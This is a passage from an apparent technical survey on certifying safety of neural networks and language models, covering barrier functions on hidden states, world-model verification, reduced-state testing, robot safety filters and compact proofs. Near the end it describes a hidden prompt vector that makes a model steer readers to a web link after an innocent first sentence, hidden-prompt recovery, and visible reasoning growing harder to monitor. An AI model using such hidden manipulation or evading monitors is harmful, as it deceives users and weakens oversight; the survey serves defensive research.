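Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, keep more of the transformer in their model. They treat depth as continuous time, as if the network had infinitely many thin layers, and include both attention and the feed-forward parts. They then add one token in front of the prompt that a controller can steer as the computation proceeds. The last token determines the next word, so they define the barrier as

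h = threshold − toxicity score of the last token

The controller pushes the first token. Through attention, the position of the first token affects how fast the last token moves. The control therefore influences the acceleration of the score but not its speed, so the proof uses a second-order barrier condition, which also limits how quickly the margin may shrink.

The theorem has two main conditions. The toxicity score must be smooth, with a non-zero slope everywhere outside the interior of the safe region, and changes in the first token must be able to push the last token in every direction. Silvestre and colleagues prove that, at any given state, the second condition holds for almost every choice of attention weights. Almost any smooth score that meets the slope condition can therefore serve as a barrier.

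This is a strong result about control, but it establishes little about toxicity. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) defines a control barrier function for discrete-time systems by two requirements. The function must be negative on every unsafe state, and from every state where it is not negative, some input must keep it from falling by more than a set fraction in one step. The first-token theorem provides a continuous-time counterpart of the second requirement, but the first depends on the classifier. The theorem could hold just as well for a score that measures how much a sentence resembles a weather forecast, in which case the controller would reliably prevent weather forecasts.

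A condition that holds for "almost every" choice of weights at each state can still fail at some state for a given network. For example, if the condition fails whenever a weight p equals the state y, only one value of p is bad for each state, but a network with p = 0.3 still fails at y = 0.3. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh et al., 2026) raises this problem and requires a check of the trained network over the whole region in which it will operate. It also notes that the correction can grow without limit where the slope of the score approaches zero, so the guarantee may fail if the controller's strength is limited.

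Singh and colleagues design a controller and run experiments, which Silvestre and colleagues did not do. Singh and colleagues also replace the bare threshold with a strict margin. Their barrier penalty becomes infinite at the margin, so in continuous time a run that starts under suitable conditions can't cross it. They also show how to use an approximate classifier. If a smooth substitute differs from the real classifier by at most 0.04 everywhere, a margin of 0.10 on the substitute leaves a margin of 0.06 on the real one, by the same subtraction as for the two tanks.

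Singh and colleagues simulate two tokens moving on a circle, so two angles describe the entire state. With a toxicity threshold of 0.5 and a required margin of 0.1, the median closest distance to the threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a filter without the margin. No run crossed the threshold, but 2 of the 150 runs came closer than the margin allows. The researchers consider it plausible that this happened because the simulation updates the controller in steps, whereas the theorem assumes it acts continuously. They say their guarantees cover the mathematical model and the toxicity score, but not a deployed language model, which has separate layers and chooses words randomly.

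Other methods act on the text. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, apply a barrier filter to the model's next token. *RBCBF* can also go back to earlier text. It treats a violation as the result of risk that builds up along the text, and uses this to choose where to intervene and change the probabilities of the next tokens. Acting on text avoids modeling the hidden state, but the link to the hazard still depends on whatever scores the text.

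### The dispute over checking world models

A barrier on a hidden state does not cover an agent's environment, so a certificate for an agent also needs a model of the part of the world where the agent acts. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (Dalrymple, 2023) argues that tests on part of a state space cannot rule out failures elsewhere. Only an argument that covers every state can do so, and Dalrymple cites existing work on verifying neural networks as evidence that such arguments are possible.

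A commenter on the post doubted that model checking, the automatic and exhaustive analysis of a system's possible behaviour, could work on a realistic world model even in principle. Some tools first query the neural network to build a table of states, actions and probabilities. For a large world, the engineer either runs out of time and leaves some entries blank, or merges states into coarser ones and relies on having merged them well.

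Dalrymple replied that coarse merging need not make a proof wrong, and pointed to interval abstractions. To build one, an engineer divides the state space into cells and, for each cell and action, computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of moving to every other cell. These bounds hold for every state in the starting cell. The model checker then uses the worst-case values within them.

Suppose the chance of failure per step is between 0.1% and 0.3%, depending on where in a cell the system is. The checker has to use 0.3% for every step, so over 100 steps it reports a failure probability of at most 26%. If the system stays where the chance is 0.1%, the true figure is 9.5%. Smaller cells would narrow the gap. The bound is correct but loose, and if it is too loose to justify the agent's policy, the operators do not release the policy, which Dalrymple regards as a disappointing outcome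 rather than a disaster.

This answers the objection about correctness but not the one about size. The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Dalrymple does not expect existing model checkers to scale well. The plan is for powerful AI to search for proofs that combine several kinds of argument instead of relying on one large table, and for world models to consist of parts that people can analyse separately. Dalrymple calls the framework for building such models the hard part.

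According to a reply in an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model only has to predict the variables that matter for the safety specification, within the range of outputs that the AI system may produce. It does not have to predict as well as the AI system does. This helps if those variables are nearly closed, unlike the water level in the tank with untracked sediment.

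Another option is to learn the abstraction. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, cites work that learns world models together with a measured abstraction error, which is the quantity needed to set a safety margin. But Delgrange says current estimates of this error are conservative and often assume the data distribution stays fixed, whereas an agent that keeps learning changes which states it visits. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut. The world model predicts the shortcut is safe, but its training data didn't include the forklifts there.

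*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* raises a different objection, that results about real-world systems are estimates and not guarantees. An estimate that a DNA synthesis machine will produce a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is worth much less than a proof that it never will. Dalrymple's post partly agrees, saying that nobody will have enough information to prove that no unlucky coincidence causes a catastrophe. It aims for guaranteed bounds on the probability of catastrophe, but these are guaranteed only relative to the world model. The difference between the model and the world adds to the error budget, and smaller cells or faster proof search don't reduce it.

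## Testing the reduced state on inputs it was not fitted to

Engineers usually measure the errors in a safety margin on a sample of inputs. A reduced state can be accurate on nearly all of that sample and still leave out something a hazard depends on. This can happen when the sample contains few or none of the inputs that matter, or when the missing part of the state varies little but has a large effect.

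### A rare input

Take a one-step memory, which outputs its previous input:

next x = u, y = x

Let u be the signal from an emergency-stop button, which is 1 when pressed and 0 otherwise. If all inputs count equally, both Gramians and the Hankel value equal 1. Now suppose the signal is 1 once in a million samples. Weighting by observed inputs replaces the reachability Gramian with the average of u², which is 0.000001. The observability Gramian is still 1, so the Hankel value falls to the square root of 0.000001, or 0.001. Dropping every value below 0.01 therefore removes the memory of the signal.

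The reduced model then always outputs 0. Its root-mean-square error on the observed inputs is 0.001, but its error after someone presses the button is 1. More data from the same source would probably not reveal the larger error, since 100,000 new samples have about a 90% chance of containing no press.

An engineer who knows about the button can give its signal full weight. This doesn't help with dangerous inputs that nobody thought to list.

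### Small variance, large effect

A reduction can also lose information that the network computes on every input. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two facts about 32 binary inputs. The easy fact was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy fact accounted for much more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

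When the researchers kept only the two directions with the highest variance, a network was still perfectly accurate on the easy fact, but its accuracy on the hard fact stayed at chance until they kept at least four. In a related experiment, features present in 10% of the data took up less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the networks computed both without error. Some image classifiers were an exception to the bias towards easy features. They gave more variance to an object's shape than to its colour, although colour was easier to learn. Lampinen and colleagues expect sparse autoencoders to have a similar bias, because training rewards them for reconstructing whatever varies most.

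A small change to the hidden layer was enough to reverse a network's answer about the hard fact. The direction that encoded the fact therefore had little variance but a strong effect on the output. Balanced truncation uses both, so it should be less likely to drop such a direction than a method based only on variance.

The same mismatch occurs in language models. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) reports that two directions carry 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's last layer. Quemy shifted the layer's state the same distance along different directions and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Shifts along the eight highest-variance directions had about a fifth of the effect of shifts along random ones, and a fiftieth of the effect of shifts along the eight that Quemy's method had selected for their influence on the output.

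Even when directions are selected by their influence, the state remains large. In six models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, keeping perplexity within 5% of its original value required 70% to 90% of the residual stream's width. A better method might need fewer directions. Rare tokens account for most of the directions needed. In GPT-2 small, eight directions were enough to preserve the prediction for 34% of tokens, but another 39% needed more than 128. An average over ordinary text is therefore weak evidence about a hazard that involves rare words, such as the names of dangerous chemicals.

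A reduced state can need far fewer directions when it serves a narrower purpose. Quemy used six numbers from a middle layer of GPT-2 small to predict fairly well how uncertain the model was about the next token. A short reduced state might therefore be enough for a hazard that depends on such a simple quantity, even where it is not enough for general text prediction.

### Brackets and computer code

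In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic test of simplified networks on new kinds of input. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and at most ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket, which the second layer does by comparing vectors of 32 numbers. The researchers simplified the model by either projecting these vectors onto a few directions, fitted to 1,000 training strings, or replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster.

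With only four dimensions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On new patterns with no deeper nesting, the original still worked almost perfectly, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably. The simplified vectors captured coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost some of the finer detail that the original used on new patterns.

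A simplified model can also do better than the original. In another experiment, Friedman and colleagues made the second layer draw on only its highest-scoring token instead of a weighted mixture. This barely changed the predictions except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original. An assessor who tested only the simplified model would overestimate the original. Tests should therefore compare the two models' outputs with each other and not just with the right answers.

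The researchers then trained four-layer transformers to predict Java code one character at a time, and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java code. The gap was largest for a head that seems to copy names from earlier in the code. When its vectors were cut from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. Compressed Mamba-2 models also lost exact recall.

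Agreement fell on some new kinds of input but not on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. Fitting the reduction to more varied data might close some of the gaps, but Friedman and colleagues point out that a weakly represented feature may be lost even when the data include it. Their models were small, and they note that simplifying many components at once might have larger effects.

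### Tests on larger models

Larger models have similar problems. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests sparse autoencoders and related dictionaries on newer web pages, financial filings and prompts designed to provoke made-up answers. On these inputs, part of the network's activity moves into directions that the dictionary covers poorly. If all the activity lay along one direction, a dictionary fitted to that direction would miss 3% of the energy after the direction turned by 10 degrees, and half after it turned by 45 degrees. The paper proves general upper and lower bounds on this loss, both proportional to the square of the distance between the old and new sets of directions.

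They also propose a repair that rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then refits it, using about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new source. On the prompts that provoke made-up answers, replacing GPT-2's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction had changed the prediction loss by 0.0406. The repair reduced that change to 0.0017. On Llama-3.1-8B the improvement was much smaller, from 0.0652 to 0.0602. The repair needs samples of the new input, so it can't protect a system the first time such input appears. Since it changes what the reduced state stands for, an engineer would also have to check any existing certificate again.

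Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, collected every autoencoder feature that ranked among the 64 strongest at any point in 280,000 tokens of web text. In Llama-3-8B, 25% of new 32-token passages from the same source needed a feature outside this collection. With eight times as much text, the figure fell to 0.3%. The paper also uses the loss of a copy of the language model that runs on the autoencoder's reconstruction to derive a certificate for the original model's average loss, which holds only for new passages drawn at random from the same source. The copy predicted the same next token as the original 67% of the time when the reconstruction replaced layer 30, but less than 1% of the time when it replaced layer 4.

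A reduction can itself create unfamiliar inputs. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) replaced the last of Mistral 7B's 32 blocks with a linear map, which raised perplexity by only 1.71. Replacing five blocks one after another raised it by 151. Errors accumulated, and each replacement changed the inputs to later blocks, so the linear maps for those blocks fitted less well. Testing each part of a reduced model on the original network's activations would miss this effect.

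*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied 270 models that classify strings of brackets. The models' internal representations of familiar strings gave good clues about which rule each model would follow on new ones. Some of these clues were useful even though the model's rule did not rely on the structures involved. An assessor could use such clues to decide what to test, but they do not bound the error of a reduced state.

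### A robot's world model outside its data

In a robot, a wrong prediction about an unfamiliar situation can make a safety filter approve a dangerous action. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, demonstrate this with a simulated car and the kind of latent-space filter described earlier. The training data contained no examples of the car entering one of the two danger zones. When the researchers had the world model predict a drive into that zone, its prediction showed the car jumping to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction may let the car enter the zone.

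To address this, the researchers train several additional networks to predict the next latent state. The networks' predictions tend to agree where training data was plentiful and differ elsewhere. The researchers subtract the part of this spread that reflects ordinary randomness and use the rest to measure uncertainty. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the predicted step as a failure and steers away from it.

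The measure has to be based on the current state and the action together, because the predicted next state can look ordinary, as it did after the car's jump. In a test where the data contained no failures, the filter based on disagreement detected 95% of unsafe states, while a filter that checked only whether the latent state looked familiar detected 56%.

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. These are the results from 1,000 random starts:

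| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Latent filter with uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The uncertainty estimate prevented a third of the failures that remained with the ordinary filter, but one attempt in five still failed. It also made the filter intervene much more often.

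Seo and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to limit the rate of false alarms. This guarantees that familiar steps will rarely trigger the filter, but it doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar steps the filter will catch, which can depend heavily on the threshold. In the test without failure data, raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%. The researchers also warn that the world model can be wrong about steps that count as familiar.

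### A test procedure

An assessor can test for these problems before anyone relies on a reduced state. The tests should measure the error in the quantity that defines the hazard, not just the overall average error.

The assessor should start by splitting the data by source, such as document, user, site or month, and holding out some sources for testing. A random split would put passages from the same document on both sides, which makes the reduced model look more accurate than it is. Splitting by source gives a fair estimate of the error on new material of a similar kind. It cannot show what happens on a different kind of input, and it will usually miss an event that occurs once in a million samples.

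The assessor can test the reduced state on a new kind of input by withholding a whole category, such as a programming language, a subject or a type of attack. The engineer fits the state to the remaining categories, the assessor tests it on the withheld one, and they repeat this for each category. Exam subjects would suit the linear maps that Kayal and Dashti fitted to Qwen2.5-3B, because the fitted directions differed between subjects. If the error is about 0.03 on nine categories and 0.4 on the tenth, the engineer knows where to add data or enlarge the state. But ten categories give only ten results, however many tokens each contains, and the next unfamiliar input may resemble none of them. A category also stops being a test of unfamiliar input once the engineer has used it to improve the fit.

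Perturbing the discarded directions can reveal a loss even if no input in the data triggers it. The assessor runs the full network, shifts its state along those directions only, lets it continue and records how far the hazard quantity moves. In the emergency-stop example, setting the memory to 1 changes the output by 1, even if nobody in the data ever pressed the button. A large effect is a warning, but it doesn't prove there is a fault, because there may be no input that produces such a shift. A small effect doesn't rule out a fault either. For example, if the hazard depends on the product of two discarded variables that are normally zero, shifting either one alone changes nothing. The assessor should also shift several directions together and repeat the test from different starting states, but can't try every combination.

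The assessor should also search for the inputs that produce the largest errors. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) does this for three published circuits, which are parts of a network that researchers believe carry out a particular task. It ranks inputs by how much the circuit's output differs from the full network's and examines the worst ones. The paper also calculates how many samples are needed to bound a high percentile of the difference, but that bound still allows larger errors on a small share of inputs.

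The largest error found depends on where the assessor searches. For the rule next x = 0.9x + 0.1x², the earlier linear fit of 0.975x is off by at most 0.025 when x is between 0 and 1. Extending the search to x = 2 raises this to 0.25. The assessor should therefore search every state that the certificate covers, and check for errors that build up over many steps as well as single-step errors. Any error larger than the certificate allows shows that the certificate's assumption is false. Even if the assessor finds no such error, an input that produces one may still exist, especially for text, where the number of possible inputs is enormous.

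### Monitoring the residual in use

Some unfamiliar inputs will appear only after deployment. Because the full network is still running, a monitor can compute the reduced state from the full one at every step, compare it with the value predicted one step earlier, and raise an alarm if the difference is larger than assumed in the certificate.

The draining tank's certificate allowed an error of up to 0.2 units a minute, but a clogged drain could raise the level from 10 to 10.5 in the first minute. A monitor would raise the alarm at that point, about four minutes before the tank could overflow, which leaves time to close the inlet. With the monitor, the engineer no longer has to prove that the error will never exceed 0.2, only that after any violation the system stays safe until someone can respond.

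The alarm threshold should come from this safety argument. A threshold that flags the most unusual 1% of past steps controls false alarms, but it may be far above or below the largest error for which the certificate still holds.

A monitor that compares only reduced states cannot detect changes in what the reduction left out. If the engineer has dropped the emergency-stop memory, pressing the button has no effect on the reduced state, so the residual stays at zero. The monitor should therefore also record the hazard quantity, the size of the discarded part of the state, and how unusual the input is. In this example, only the input check gives advance warning, and it comes just one step before the output changes.

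An agent may take an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a database. The monitor has to assess such an action before the agent takes it, from a prediction of its consequences, and that prediction may be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

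## Whether people must be able to read the state

Proofs, tests and monitors can all run on numbers that nobody has named. In the tank argument, though, knowing that the state was a water level let the engineer state the hazard as a level above 12 and let a colleague check the argument. It also helped people notice what the argument left out, because someone who has seen a clogged drain may ask about sediment when they read "level" and "inflow".

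Of these, only checking is easy to automate. A program can check that no permitted step leaves the safe set, even when the state variables are unlabelled mixtures of two tanks' levels. But someone has to supply the formula that links those mixtures to an overflow, and the program will not detect that the formula describes the wrong tank or that the model leaves out sediment.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of a computation whose internal patterns do not reveal what it computes. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A tank controller built this way would have a compact and closed state that looks like random digits. The proof that the level stays below 12 would still be valid, but without the key nobody could tell from the digits which states are dangerous or whether a variable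 is missing.

Dhor and Chen argue from a theorem and an experiment that the states engineers can certify are not usually readable. If they are right, it matters more whether people must be able to read the state.

### Modes and principal directions

Dhor and Chen fitted linear Koopman models to the layers of transformers and compared two sets of directions, the modes and the principal directions. The modes are the eigenvectors of the fitted matrix A. Without input, a state along a mode keeps its direction from one step to the next and only changes in size. The principal directions are those along which the states vary most, and researchers often look at them first when trying to interpret a network.

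Principal directions are always at right angles to each other, but modes need not be. A matrix whose modes are not at right angles is called non-normal, so its modes and principal directions cannot be the same set. This proof sketch assumes that A is stable, that its eigenvalues are distinct, and that the inputs are random and independent from step to step.

Their example has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5:

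next z1 = 0.9 × z1 + c × z2 + noise

next z2 = 0.5 × z2 + noise

The two noise terms are independent and have variance 1, and c sets how strongly z2 drives z1. Solving for the modes and the long-run variances gives these angles:

| c | Between the two modes | From the high-variance direction to the nearest mode | From the low-variance direction to the nearest mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0° | 0° |
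| 0.4 | 45° | 4° | 41° |
| 100 | 0.23° | 0.04° | 89.7° |

The last row matches the case Dhor and Chen report. They set c so that the condition number of the modes is about 500. This number is 1 when the modes are at right angles and grows as the angles between them shrink. The condition number was 495 in their fit to Qwen3-8B-Base, 79 for GPT-2 small and 38 for Gemma-2-2B.

The angle of 89.7 degrees belongs to the direction with less variance. The high-variance direction almost coincides with a mode, so someone who looked only there would find that mode but miss z2. The variance of z2 is only 1.3, compared with about 185,000 for z1, but one unit of z2 adds 100 units to z1 a step later.

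The angles also depend on the units. If the engineer measures z1 in units 100 times larger, c falls from 100 to 1 and the angle between the modes grows from 0.23 to 22 degrees, while the eigenvalues stay the same. Before fitting, Dhor and Chen rescale their functions so that all directions have roughly the same variance, and no direction has clearly the greatest variance after that. They acknowledge that the theorem concerns the fitted functions under random inputs, not the raw residual stream under real attention outputs. They also note that it predicts a difference between the two sets but not which is more useful.

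### A test on a known circuit

To find out which set is more useful, Dhor and Chen turned to a circuit in GPT-2 small that other researchers had already mapped. Given "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bag to", the model should continue with "Anna". The effect of interest is how much higher it scores the right name than the wrong one. Over 4,096 prompts of this kind, they removed directions from the residual stream at layer 9 and measured how much of the effect disappeared:

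| Directions removed | Principal directions | Koopman modes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 25% |
| 32 | 67% | 41% |

Removing random directions never cut the effect by more than 7%. The modes therefore account for part of this behaviour, though less of it than the principal directions do.

The modes also failed to single out the attention heads that copy the name. Even a selection of 96 of the 128 modes reached an alignment of only 0.26 with those heads, compared with 0.125 for random directions and a target of 0.8.

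The choice of modes was unstable too. When Dhor and Chen picked the 16 modes that contributed most to the effect in separate samples of text, the spaces they spanned had a median agreement of only 0.29. The eigenvalues converge with more data, but at these sample sizes the modes an engineer would pick still vary between samples. An interpretation of the 16 modes from one fit might therefore not apply to the next.

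Training for closure did not solve this. The penalty made the eigenvalues of sparse autoencoders more reproducible, but it reduced the similarity between features from different training runs from 0.53 to 0.43.

The principal directions lose most of their advantage over the modes for predicting layers further ahead. Dhor and Chen predicted later layers from a few directions of an earlier one and scored the directions on a scale from 0 for the best possible to 1 for random. The modes never outperformed the principal directions, but the gap shrank from 0.48 one layer ahead to 0.12 nine layers ahead.

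### Whether high-variance directions are readable

Dhor and Chen conclude that the object an engineer can reliably identify is different from the one a person can read. This assumes that people can read principal directions, which neither the theorem nor the experiment establishes. The experiment measured how much each set influences one behaviour, but did not test whether people could say what any direction means.

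High variance is often a poor guide to meaning. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single direction carries 91% to 93% of the variance in five middle layers of Pythia-160M, compared with 4% to 5% before training. After the model's final normalisation step, the top direction's share is only 6%. In GPT-2 small, Quemy removed all variation along the two directions that carry 90% of the last layer's variance, and the predictions on a sample passage got no worse. Salfati kept only eight high-variance directions of GPT-2, which hold about 95% of the variance, and perplexity rose to 3,441, which means the model could barely predict text.

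Reading directions in order of variance also favours easy facts. In the small network that learned an easy and a hard fact equally well, the easy fact explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. According to Lampinen and colleagues, even the individual units that encode the hard fact mostly respond more to the easy one. Someone who named each unit after whatever drives it most would therefore rarely mention the hard fact. A network trained on both facts also looked very similar to one trained only on the easy fact. Lampinen and colleagues noted in their earlier study that high-variance features are important, but other features matter too.

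The theorem therefore shows only that two mathematical descriptions of a linear model differ. It does not show that a certified state has to be unreadable, and it does not prevent certification. An engineer can use the modes to prove that a set is invariant and then rewrite the set in any other coordinates, including readable ones if they exist. The experiment is better evidence against readable modes, because the modes did not match the known heads and changed between samples. When a safety case needs both a certified property and a readable explanation, Dhor and Chen advise using two tools and stating where each applies.

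### Marking the hazard with examples or an image

People can often recognise a failure even when they cannot read the state. For the robot that lifted a bag of sweets, they labelled images of spills, and a classifier learned to find spills in the latent state. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user choose the hazard after training by showing the robot a picture. A robot that sweeps chocolates across a table might receive a photo of chocolates lying where they should not be. The method has four parts:

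1. A world model turns the photo and the current camera image into latent states.
2. A small network, the projector, converts both states into vectors whose similarity shows how close the scene is to the pictured failure.
3. A threshold on this similarity defines failure. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from labelled pairs of images so that it catches a chosen share of failures, such as 90%.
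4. A value function estimates how close to the pictured failure the robot will come even if it does its best to stay away. If the estimate crosses the threshold, the filter overrides the robot's usual controller.

During AnySafe's training, any image in the data can serve as the user's photo. In simulation, AnySafe kept a car out of the chosen zone in 92% of 250 runs that started from states where the car could avoid it, about the same as a filter trained for a single zone (91%). On a real robot arm, Agrawal and colleagues compared AnySafe with three filters, each built for one forbidden region. When the photo showed a region between two of these, only AnySafe classified it as unsafe.

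Nobody has to name a component of the latent state, but the safety argument rests on a learned classifier. A 90% guarantee allows one failure in ten to go unrecognised, and it applies only to failures like those in the labelled pairs. The guarantee covers the similarity measure but not the value function, whose errors Agrawal and colleagues assume are small. The method is limited to hazards that resemble images the world model was trained on.

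Human-readable quantities also enter through the training labels. Agrawal and colleagues trained the projector on the car's true position and, for the robot arm, on the objects' pixel coordinates. When they compared raw latent states instead of projected ones, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe states fell from 94% to 76%. Someone still had to know which quantities define the hazard, even though the filter no longer uses them explicitly.

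A state must contain enough information to predict a hazard, not just describe it. When the filter received only the projector's vectors, which keep the car's position but lose its heading, the share of safe runs fell from 92% to 50%. The position shows whether the car is in the forbidden zone, but predicting whether it is about to enter also requires the heading.

### Hazards nobody labelled

A classifier covers only the hazards that someone thought to label. Suppose the photo shows chocolates in the left corner of the table, and the robot keeps the chocolates away from there but spills coffee on a laptop. The similarity to the photo stays low throughout. The 90% guarantee doesn't help, because the labelled pairs contain no spilled coffee.

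A readable state gives people a chance to catch this in advance. Someone who sees that the state consists of the positions of the brush and the chocolates may notice that the cup is missing, which they couldn't tell from twelve unnamed numbers. But they will notice only if they know that cups matter. Names can also mislead, as when a unit that carries a hard fact is given the name of an easy one.

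Testing can replace some of the need for people to read the state. An assessor can detect a missing variable without naming it, by withholding whole categories of input or disturbing the directions that the reduction discarded. But these tests measure how much a hazard quantity changes, so someone must already have chosen that quantity. They are therefore better at finding unknown causes of a known hazard than at finding unknown hazards.

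Engineers can also label what is allowed and treat everything else as a failure. The robot filter that treated unfamiliar steps as failures worked similarly, and it intervened far more often than the ordinary filter. Protecting against unlabelled hazards can therefore greatly limit a system's ability to do its job.

### Inferring a language model's state from its text

People might hope to follow a language model's internal state by reading the text it writes. Control theorists call a system observable if its outputs determine its initial state. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) prove a related result, that an observer who has seen enough of a language model's output can work out its present state.

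The proof tracks the model's context window, which holds a fixed number of tokens. Each new token pushes out the oldest. If the window holds 1,000 tokens, an observer who never saw the prompt knows the last 200 after the model outputs 200, and the whole window after it outputs 1,000. An observer who wrote the prompt knows the window from the start. Anyone who knows the window and has the model's weights can recompute every internal number. They can infer the state this way but still can't read it, because they can calculate millions of numbers without knowing what any of them means.

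The proof fails if the provider adds a hidden system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not see. These instructions stay in the context window however much the model writes, so two different system prompts can lead to the same text through different internal states.

Liu and colleagues tested how often different system prompts produce the same text, using 100 one-token prompts and models that always chose the likeliest next token. After up to 100 tokens of output, the largest group of prompts that still gave identical text made up about 35% of them for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. When the hidden prompt was a vector that corresponds to no word, the shares were about 70% and 15%. A user can narrow the possibilities by choosing the question well. An optimised question shrank the largest group in GPT-2 to about 1% of 1,000 candidates, which still leaves around ten that the user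 can't tell apart.

Two outputs can also start identically and diverge later. Liu and colleagues constructed a hidden vector for LLaMA-2-7B that left the first sentence of an answer unchanged but made the model direct the reader to a web link in the second. Someone who read only the first sentence could not have known that the model was in a different state. Constructing such vectors took less than ten minutes on ordinary graphics cards.

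An observer who sees more than the text can infer more. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, 2025) describes a method that recovers hidden prompts from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. In one test, the method recovered 60% of prompts exactly, compared with 17% for earlier methods.

A prompt can be recovered exactly from a language model's internal states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states at the last token. The result covers standard transformers with random starting weights and ordinary training. Their algorithm rebuilds the prompt from the states at every position in one layer. Starting at the beginning, it tries possible tokens at each position until one reproduces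 the recorded state. Rounding numbers inside a model could make two states coincide, but Nikolaou and colleagues found no such case in billions of comparisons across six models.

A hidden prompt therefore prevents an outside observer who sees only text from inferring the state, but not an assessor to whom the provider gives the prompt or the internal states. A safety argument that relies on inferring the state should make that access a condition. The internal states are numbers, which the assessor must still interpret. The nearest thing to a readable state is visible reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. This text is becoming a less dependable record, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

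## Giving guarantees without any reduced state

An engineer who can't find a good reduced state can still prove properties of a network's outputs directly. Some researchers turn an explanation of how a network works into a proof of its accuracy. Others calculate bounds from repeated trials, or compare the network with a small model trained on only one subject. These guarantees cover different inputs, and most apply to a single answer.

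### Compact proofs

If a network has finitely many possible inputs, running it on all of them and counting the right answers proves its exact accuracy, but this soon takes too long as the number of inputs grows. A compact proof uses knowledge of the network's mechanism to establish a lower bound on the accuracy with less computation.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) write a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number, then prove that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy, and the running time measures the length of the proof. The program is based on an explanation of how the network works. If that explanation doesn't fit the network, the bound is low but still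 valid.

They tested this on 151 small transformers that read four integers between 0 and 63 and report the largest. Each network has one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, so the largest number gets most of the attention and the head copies it to the output.

There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. One shortcut works because attention computes a weighted average. For example, the network must output 50 on the input 10, 20, 50, 30 if it outputs 50 on all the simpler inputs that contain 50, end in 30 and use at most one other number, such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. The program therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers. Even shorter proofs use more of the mechanism so that only combinations of two need checking, and use worst-case bounds for everything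 the explanation leaves out.

| What the program goes through | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70% |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of worst cases | 2 million | 35% |

The last two rows differ in how the program adds up parts of the network. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0, but a program that takes the worst case of each part separately gets −10. The better program moves the average effect of the second part into the first before it computes the worst case, which removes most of this gap.

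Small unexplained errors are harder to deal with. The matrix that determines attention is a product of several others, and its strongest direction is about 620 times as strong as the next. Keeping only that direction of the finished product causes little error. Simplifying each factor before multiplying would take less computation, but the program then has to allow for the factors' errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the accuracy bound worthless. For example, 100 independent errors of size 1 typically add up to about 10, but in the worst case to 100. Error bounds for reduced models grow from layer to layer for the same reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in a real network.

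### How far compact proofs have scaled

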